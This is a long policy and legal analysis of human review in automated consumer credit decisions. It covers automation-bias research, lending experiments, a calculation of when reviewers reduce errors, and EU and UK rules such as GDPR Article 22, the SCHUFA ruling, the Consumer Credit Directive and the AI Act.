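A lender might want a reviewer to correct errors, add facts the model lacks, give the applicant reasons, or answer for the outcome. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) uses them as a starting point for its study of consumer lending. The table gives an example of each role.

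| Role | What the person might do at a lender |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that a file mixes up two women's records, and reverse the refusal |
| Resilience | Stop the software or take over when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Consider the applicant as a person, so that a machine alone does not judge her |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision if it was wrong |
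| Stand-in | Show outsiders that a human took part |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that software would otherwise replace |
| Interface | Help the applicant deal with the software |

One person can fill some of these roles and fail at others. For example, an officer may explain a refusal patiently but never catch a mistake, or take the blame for a decision they had no power to change. Most experiments test only the corrective role, so they cannot show that a reviewer is useless in the other eight.

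Züger and her colleagues held roundtables, interviewed experts and mapped who does what in a German lending decision. They propose handling special cases as an additional role, which fits the caseworker who approved a mortgage for parents on leave. They also count as "in the loop" anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage, including design. By that definition, the risk team that chose 580 is in the loop and the officer who posted the letter probably isn't. The definition directs attention to the people with real influence, but it would also let a lender claim a human in the loop for a refusal that nobody looked at.

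### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Another 14 emphasise that staff must have discretion to depart from the software's advice. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the term precisely. Green argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make bad systems look acceptable while shifting blame onto junior staff.

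The first charge rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it properly. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when a reviewer does not compare dates of birth because the software has not flagged the file. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the reviewer sees that the dates differ but still follows the software's recommendation to refuse the loan.

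Experts make these mistakes too. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with it, though we can't tell from that figure whether they made more errors in total than they would have without AI. In London, police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

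People also override systems when they should not. In several parts of the United States, judges often reject software recommendations to release a defendant before trial, usually to detain the person. They are also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Any information judges have that the software lacks would not easily explain this racial gap.

Training and explanations have helped less than policymakers hoped. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations of a system's reasoning can make people trust it more, even when it is wrong. Green attributes much of the difficulty to the task itself, because organisations usually buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

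Green mentions one encouraging exception, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. They may have done better because screeners have the details of the report as well as the score, and can notice when the two do not match.

### Experiments with loans

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether an algorithm's advice made people more accurate, whether people knew when to rely on it, and whether they used it without bias. Members of the public recruited online used the algorithm's risk estimates to make predictions about loans and about the release of defendants before trial. The advice could improve accuracy, but when people departed from it, they usually did so in the wrong cases, and they could not judge well how accurate the algorithm was.

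People's adjustments to the algorithm's estimates also introduced racial bias. In an earlier experiment on pretrial release by the same researchers, participants were 36.4% more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimate and 21.5% less likely to lower it when the defendant was Black.

Risk estimates can also change what people think a decision is about. According to Green's review, the experiments in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) suggest that people who see a risk estimate give risk more weight against other considerations without noticing. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk about this research, describes the change as greater risk aversion. If loan officers react in the same way, an officer who sees a 12% risk of default will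 think more about the possible default and less about what the applicant needs the money for, and might refuse the loan despite having full power to approve it.

The participants in these experiments were not loan officers, and their decisions affected no real loans. For a larger experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. They made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. These decisions were also simulated, but inexperience is unlikely to explain the result.

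In real lending, people can do worse than software even when they decide for themselves. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but they did worse on risky and complicated ones, which are the loans a traffic-light system tends to send to a person.

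### Where lenders' judgement helped

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a firm that gives these lenders a risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late. The study covered 428 lenders with nearly 500,000 borrowers between them. The researchers randomly chose half the lenders to receive a new slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The other half saw only the model's figures.

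Lenders who received the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and their average increase was much larger than their average cut. Afterwards, their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the comparison group's customers.

The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For public companies and private firms that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. This supports the idea that people help when they have information the model lacks. For example, a supplier who has visited a small workshop may know that it has just won a large order, while the model has almost no data about the business.

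Lenders used the slider for other purposes too. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their later orders from these customers grew more. Costello and her colleagues suggest that these lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win business. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the lender's goals, since the model was built only to predict late payment.

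The experiment was short, and lenders without the slider could still depart from the model, so it compared more discretion with less. It also studied suppliers who often deal with the same customers for years. An analyst who reviews a stranger's application for 5,000 euros has no such relationship and has to ask for any extra facts.

Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, told ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that loan officers in a second field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. In some cases, disagreeing with the software led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers.

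At least one lender that had left its loan decisions to AI has brought people back. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to slides on the research, titled *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all the company's loan decisions until 2020, and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has processed every application and loan officers have made the final decision. The company presumably expected its officers to add something, but the change alone does not prove that they do.

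### When does review reduce errors?

Even fairly careful reviewers can increase the number of errors if the system is already good. Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong, meaning the lender would have decided differently under its own rules with an accurate and complete file. Reviewers look at every decision and correct 30% of the wrong ones, but they also reverse 4% of the 950 right ones. This raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 73.

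The reviewers correct 15 errors and introduce 38. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 73, even though the reviewers are more than seven times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

To find when review helps, let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *r* the share of right decisions that they reverse. Review reduces errors when it corrects more than it introduces:

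*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*)

Dividing both sides by *r* × *e* gives

*c* / *r* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

With *e* at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If they still catch only 30% of the errors, they must reverse fewer than 1.6% of the right decisions. If they still reverse 4% of the right decisions, they must catch more than 76% of the errors.

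The same reviewers would improve a worse system:

| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 60 |
| Errors introduced | 38 | 32 |
| Errors after review | 73 | 172 |

Review therefore helps most where the case for using the software is weakest. A lender with a good system can still benefit if it sends reviewers only the doubtful files. Suppose the lender can identify 100 applications that contain 30 of the 50 errors. At the same rates, reviewers would correct 9 errors and introduce about 3, reducing the total from 50 to about 44. This assumes that reviewers are as good at hard cases as at easy ones, which the car-loan experiment gives some reason to doubt.

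Put more simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of all reversals are right, because every reversal either corrects an error or creates one. In the first example, the reviewers made 53 reversals and were right in 15, or 28%. A lender that only counted reversals would take those 53 as evidence of active oversight.

An error count treats all errors as equally bad, but some cost the lender more than others. At the earlier cut-off of a 10% default risk, an analyst who overrides refusals makes the lender money only if more than nine out of ten of those borrowers repay. If only slightly more than half repaid, the lender would lose a great deal of money.

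### What a reviewer needs

An officer who confirms 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is enough time to read a score, but not to phone an employer or request a record from the credit bureau. A lender that wants reviewers to add facts has to pay for the time this takes, and would probably do better to have them examine 20 files properly than glance at 200.

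A reviewer who sees only the score and an explanation of it has little to check it against. The original records would help more because they can contain evidence that does not depend on the model, such as two different dates of birth. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms if they must make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. A lender could hide the score until the analyst has recorded a view, but this takes longer, and the analyst might cling to a bad first impression.

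Reviewers must have the authority to change a result without asking permission in each case. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, and Green wants researchers to evaluate such rules. These rules may discourage careless overrides, but they will also discourage good ones if a reviewer can agree with one click but has to complete a form and attend a meeting to disagree. A lender could reduce this imbalance by also requiring written reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed.

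As long as managers react only when loans default, a loan officer is safer letting the algorithm's refusal stand than overriding it. Managers can change this by judging officers on how good their reasons were at the time rather than on how a single loan turned out.

Someone has to check whether the overrides are right. Green recommends tracking them for racial disparities, for instance. Repayment records can test only the overrides that led to a loan. To test the others, a lender could plant files with known errors among the real ones, then count how many errors the analysts catch and how many decisions they reverse on files without errors.

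Feeling responsible may make reviewers more attentive, but it cannot replace any of these conditions. A conscientious officer who has two minutes and no records will still miss the other woman's telephone bill.

### Could penalties keep oversight real?

A client who pays a company to review automated decisions cannot easily tell whether its reviewers are skilled. Bauer points out that their skill does not show in ordinary results, and that it declines when the software is good because the reviewers then get little practice at catching errors. European law requires effective oversight for some systems, but a regulator can more easily check that a firm appointed and trained a reviewer than that the reviewer would notice a mistake.

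Bauer models whether a contractual penalty could solve the problem, with the review company promising to pay if its oversight fails. A company with incompetent reviewers would have to pay more often, so a large enough penalty would distinguish good reviewers from bad ones.

Suppose a failure costs the client 100,000 euros, and the client can prove only half of all failures. The penalty must then be 200,000 euros to cover the client's losses on average. If the reviewer and the software rely on the same AI model, they tend to make the same errors, which is assumed here to make failures harder to prove. If the chance of proof falls to 40%, the penalty must rise to 250,000 euros. The penalty must also be small enough for the company to afford and for a court to enforce, and courts often refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual loss.

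English courts can uphold a penalty larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would recognise an interest in reliable oversight only where a market for such oversight already exists. But that market depends on penalties larger than the loss, so low expectations can perpetuate themselves. In Bauer's model, a temporary loss of insurance can push a market into this state, and restoring the insurance does not reverse the change.

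This is a theoretical result. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from behaviour. He knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The model covers penalties in contracts, not fines from regulators. Its more secure conclusion is that a client learns almost nothing about the quality of the reviewers from a small penalty that is hard to trigger. A large penalty can also do harm, because a reviewer who fears it may refuse every doubtful applicant.

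### A reviewer as an excuse

Green's second criticism would hold even if reviewers were good at their jobs. Officials can praise an algorithm as better than people and, when critics object to its errors, answer that a person makes the final decision. Austria's employment service, for example, called its algorithm objective and precise, but also described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

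When something goes wrong, the reviewer is convenient to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from their facial recognition system. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the technology had not failed. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved criticism for relying on the match, but they had not decided to buy the system.

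Courts can rely on human discretion in the same way. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a risk tool, in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green finds this contradictory, since a tool that is never allowed to change a sentence has no purpose. This objection goes slightly too far, because a tool could properly influence some sentences without influencing this one. But the court had serious doubts about the tool's accuracy, and warning judges does not make the scores more accurate.

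Green's examples show that officials use human oversight as a defence, but not how often a legislature would have banned or improved a system without that defence. The defence is still dangerous. If a bank's only answer to evidence of unfair loan refusals is that an officer signs each letter, it has given no reason to think the refusals are fair.

### The regulators' doubts in 2026

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that financial regulators had similar doubts about human review of generative AI. Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, considered human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the technology's risks. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process in which they use it.

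In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, called this a potential shift because officials had insisted for years that the existing rules were enough.

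Banks and insurers had already told the regulator much the same. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that participants thought agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several preferred testing and monitoring whole systems and limiting what they can do. Firms save money when they need fewer reviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the officials' doubts.

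Breeden was discussing agents that trade or make payments, which may take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to read one. A personal loan application needs only one result, and the applicant can usually wait a day for it, so her argument does not rule out human review of refusals. It applies more directly to a lender whose agent collects documents, searches the web and changes risk ratings before any analyst opens the file. An analyst who approves only the final result may not see the search that attached someone else's fraud trial to the application.

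### Making the institution justify the system

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight will work. Then the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after the council has discussed their reports in public and approved them.

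Green would divide decisions between people and software according to how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision requires. Software would mostly handle a decision if the algorithm is trustworthy and little judgement is needed, while people alone would decide if the algorithm is untrustworthy and much judgement is needed. People would also decide in the remaining cases, unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Agencies would run experiments first with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the system, and would keep monitoring it afterwards.

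This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, and it would expose cases where the human reviewer has no real role. It might also have stopped Robodebt. Welfare organisations identified the averaging error soon after the scheme expanded, and could have done so earlier if the government had been obliged to publish its method. A Cabinet committee did approve the scheme, but its brief left out averaging, so approval protects people only if the report is accurate and outsiders can read it.

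Green's preference for human decisions in doubtful cases is harder to defend. An agency would have to prove that its algorithm helps, but it could keep its existing human process without proving anything. In the car-loan experiment, the human process did worse. A fairer rule would require testing both and counting the errors and delays of each.

The second stage also fits private lenders poorly. Voters have good reason to decide how the state treats them, but few would want their council to review each bank's scorecard. A financial supervisor could receive the report instead and publish a summary, although it would be less directly accountable to the public than a council.

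A lender can test in advance whether its analysts would catch a mistake like the wrong telephone bill in one woman's file. It could give them 1,000 old applications, 50 of them with another person's debts added, and count both the false debts they find and the correct decisions they wrongly change. Testing a system in advance will not find the error in her own file, so she still needs someone who can check the records and reverse the refusal.

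## When do European and British law require a human in a credit decision?

Neither EU nor British law generally requires a person to consider a loan application before the lender refuses it. Both give the applicant a right to human intervention afterwards if the decision counts as automated. New EU consumer credit rules extend that right to decisions that software only helped to make.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

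The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under its Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Three conditions must all hold:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
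- **It is based solely on automated processing.** This includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their finances or reliability.
- **It has a legal effect on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.** An office that cancels a benefit changes someone's legal position. A lender that refuses a loan usually doesn't, because the applicant had no right to the money, but the refusal can still affect her significantly.

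The EU's highest court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although the phrase "right not to be subject" might suggest that the applicant has to object first. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

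Most lenders would turn to the contract exception, but it is unclear how strict its "necessary" requirement is. An online lender with 50,000 applications a year can argue that its staff could not read them all in reasonable time. A small lender with 20 a week would find that harder to argue, since an employee could read them in a day or two.

Article 22 therefore seldom requires a lender to involve a person before refusing an application. If an exception applies, the lender can automate every decision and involve a person only when an applicant asks.

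### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 was written with one organisation and one applicant in mind, but a credit decision often involves a bureau as well as a lender. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit bureau in the case.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose which facts it used or how it weighted them, on the grounds that these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

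In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice said that it could, because all three conditions were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, so the processing was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

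The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require the bureau to explain its score. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally would not know how the bureau had calculated the score, so an applicant might get no useful explanation from either company.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law might authorise SCHUFA's scoring. It had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates how companies use scores but contains little about how bureaus produce them. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision was valid, and added that if it was not, SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition.

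A bureau might try the contract exception instead, although it has no contract with the applicant. Before the judgment, GRC World Forums pointed out that the GDPR refers to a contract with "a" data controller, meaning an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. The applicant's contract with the bank might therefore be enough. The judgment does not settle this. If the argument succeeded, the bureau would need its own staff to hear people who dispute their scores.

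### Two decisions in one refusal

In the loan case, the lender refuses everyone who scores below 580, so it draws strongly on the bureau's score. The bureau made an automated decision when it calculated the score of 571, and the lender made another when its software marked the application "refuse". The privacy lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the bureau and the lender must then comply with Article 22.

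The woman already had a right to see her data at the bureau and have mistakes corrected. The SCHUFA ruling adds a right to learn how the bureau calculated her score of 571 and, if the bureau relies on a contract or consent, to contest the score with one of its employees. That employee can compare the two dates of birth in the records, which the loan officer does not have.

The law is less clear when a lender gives the score some weight but also looks at other things. Mondaq, a legal publisher, identified the practical meaning of "draws strongly" as the main open question. In the German traffic-light system, a red mark leads to immediate rejection, so the lender draws strongly on whatever produced it. If analysts read the payslips of applicants with a yellow mark and approve about half of them, a court might well find that the bureau's score no longer determines the result.

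A bureau could therefore sell the same score to two banks and be making an automated decision for one while only supplying information to the other. It cannot tell from its own computers which bank is which. It could ask each bank to promise in the contract not to rely heavily on scores, but a bank loses nothing by signing that. Refusal rates would be better evidence, because a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score is probably relying heavily on the score, despite its promise.

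### What explanation does the applicant get?

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned an even smaller transaction, a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The phone company refused a customer, CK, the contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, however, suggested that her credit was very good.

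An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the company had already done its duty. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same method over twelve months, so that CK could check what it told her.

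The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if the process is complex, but a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow them.

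The judges suggested it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, the bureau in the loan case could write that the woman's score would have been 594 without the unpaid telephone bill. She would see that she was refused the loan because of the bill, and she would know the bill was not hers.

This kind of explanation is much less helpful to someone who thinks the model is unfair. It would not show whether an unpaid telephone bill should lower anyone's score by 23 points. Someone would have to examine the model and the loans behind it to judge that, and the bureau would probably object that these are trade secrets.

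The court also answered that objection. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that normally refused people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges ruled that such a blanket rule was not allowed. The authority or court may still withhold the formula from the applicant, but only after seeing it.

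CK's right helped her little in practice. More than five years after she won in Austria, the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her about a contract for 10 euros a month.

### The new Consumer Credit Directive

These explanation duties apply mainly to solely automated decisions, so a lender can reduce them by giving an employee real influence over the decision. The new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2023), has a lower threshold and applies whenever assessing a consumer's creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The woman's 5,000-euro loan is well below the directive's 100,000-euro limit.

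Article 18 of the directive gives consumers a right to human intervention in three parts:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to put their own point of view to the lender;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision, if they ask for one.

A lender that refuses someone credit must tell her without delay. If automated processing played a part, the lender must also tell her so, and explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. In the loan case, the officer wrote only that the lender could not offer her the loan, so the letter would not meet this requirement.

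The lender's one-line rule may also conflict with the directive. The directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and forbids them from basing the assessment solely on credit history. A lender that looks only at a bureau score calculated only from past debts and repayments seems to do what the directive forbids. It could reply that this ban exists to stop irresponsible lending, and that a quick refusal involves no lending. But the directive also requires the assessment to be in the consumer's interest, and makes no exception for assessments that end in refusal.

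Lenders must comply from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. But a directive takes effect through national law, so if a country has not passed its law in time, an applicant there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private bank.

Scholars disagree about how much the new right will achieve, or at least about which laws to rely on. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, doubts that the safeguards will help consumers much. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Tratamiento automatizado de datos en la concesión de crédito*, argues that the directive needs the GDPR and the EU's AI Act alongside it. For example, the directive entitles the woman to a review but does not specify what training the reviewer needs or which records they must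 look at.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to setting a standard for the people who do the work. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. Several of the companies in the loan case therefore have duties under the Act.

The vendor must design its system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before first use, the company must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for oversight. This assessment resembles the written justification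 that Ben Green wants from public agencies, except that nobody outside the company has to approve it.

None of this requires a person to read each application. The lender could let its software decide every case while trained staff watched for odd patterns and had the power to intervene. When police or others use AI to identify people remotely by their faces, the act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit.

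Applicants also gain rights. The lender must tell them that it uses a high-risk system, even if the system only assists its staff. Anyone seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for one, as it often does in consumer credit.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the fixed dates on 7 May 2026, and the change became law that summer. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists the duty to inform people among the provisions the agreement covered. Until the duties apply, a refused applicant has to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

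Some lenders may never come under these duties, because the act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the line of code that compares 571 with 580. It clearly covers a neural network that produces scores. Lawyers can argue either way about old scorecards built with simple statistics. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive do not make this distinction, so the clerk's mistake would give the woman the same rights under each of them whether or not the bureau used AI.

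### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other laws. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

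The proposal would have settled the doubt about the small lender with 20 applications a week, which could have automated its decisions without showing that its staff were too busy. It would mainly have changed when a lender may automate, and refused applicants would still have had the right to human intervention.

Supporters called the change a clarification. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that it would make it easier to automate decisions about people. The objection has some force because the safeguards, which would have remained, help only applicants who appeal.

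The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were not keen either. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. Parliament moved in a similar direction. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

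Talks between governments then stalled over the package as a whole. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that officials took the text off the agenda of the meeting that was due to approve it and left it to Ireland, which was about to take over the Council's presidency. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October.

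Summaries of that position describe changes to the GDPR, including its rules on pseudonymised data, scientific research and data breaches. Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions Article 22. That fits earlier reports that governments had dropped the change, although the summaries may be incomplete. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now, because negotiations can't begin until Parliament has agreed on its own position.

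### What the United Kingdom changed

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but has since relaxed the rules on automated decisions further than the Commission proposed to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A British lender no longer has to justify an automated refusal under one of the three exceptions. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as its legitimate business interests, and it must provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions still apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as medical records.

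The lender must still give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the woman had applied in Leeds, she could have asked for a person to intervene, but she could not have argued that the lender should never have automated the decision.

These safeguards apply to significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". The act does not define that phrase in detail, but it requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count. The regulator, the ICO, uses the same test in its draft guidance, which does not bind the courts.

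British law is less clear about credit bureaus. The SCHUFA judgment came after the United Kingdom had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. A British bureau can still argue that it only supplies a score and that the lender decides. If a court agreed, the applicant could have an incorrect telephone bill removed but might get no proper explanation of the score, a gap that worried the EU's judges.

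### Would a token reviewer satisfy these rules?

A lender might use a token reviewer in two ways. It could have an officer click "confirm" before each refusal to claim that the decision was not automated. Or it could automate decisions openly and give appeals to someone who always upholds the automated decision.

| Law | Does a click before the refusal avoid the rule? | What does the law require of a person who reviews a refusal? |
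|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | Human intervention, with no detailed standard |
| Consumer Credit Directive | No, because any automated processing in the assessment is enough | A review of the assessment and the decision, with no detailed standard |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | No, because it also covers systems that only assist staff | No individual review, but overseers need competence, training and authority |
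| United Kingdom | No, because the involvement must be meaningful | Human intervention, with no detailed standard |

The answer for the GDPR is only "probably" because its text uses the word "solely", and a lender could argue that one click makes a decision partly human. The EU's data protection authorities reject this argument. Their guidelines, last revised in 2018, require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The loan officer would fail that test because they cannot approve anyone below 580.

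The SCHUFA judgment gives a lender another reason not to rely on the click. Under the judgment, a credit bureau's calculation of a score counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the score in almost every case. That is right about the bureau's calculation, but the judges did not examine what bank staff did or rule on whether the bank's own refusal was solely automated.

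An officer who has real authority to override the system but never uses it is harder to classify. A lender could point to the manual, the training certificates and the override button as evidence of human involvement. As with the police risk tool in Durham, a record of constant agreement with the system would not by itself show whether the officer's involvement was genuine.

The laws offer the least protection when a person reviews a refusal only as a formality. All except the AI Act give the applicant a right to have a person look at her case, but none gives her a right to a different result. The lender also does not have to publish how often its reviewers reverse refusals.

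Even a conscientious reviewer at the lender might uphold the refusal, because the applicant's file would show an unpaid telephone bill and a score of 571, and the software would appear to have worked. The applicant would probably have to get the bureau to correct the record and then ask the lender to assess her again. The GDPR normally gives the bureau a month to answer, by which time she may have borrowed the money elsewhere at a higher rate.

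## Who is liable for a wrong or unlawful automated credit decision?

Suppose the lender would have charged the woman 8% a year over three years. While she waits for the bureau to correct its records, she borrows the 5,000 euros elsewhere at 14%. Her monthly payment is about 171 euros instead of 157, and over the three years she pays about 510 euros more. To get that money back, she has to show that somebody broke a legal duty to her and that she didn't get the original loan because of the breach.

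The second point depends on her corrected score. If it is 594, she is above the cut-off of 580 and lost the loan because of the other woman's telephone bill. If it is 575, the lender would have refused her anyway, so she has no financial loss to claim. An applicant with accurate records who was refused because of a predicted 12% risk of default is in an even weaker position. He might well have repaid, but an incorrect forecast is not in itself unlawful.

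The table lists the main claims and penalties, as if the same refusal had happened in each place.

| Party | What it may have to answer for | What somebody must prove | What the woman could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
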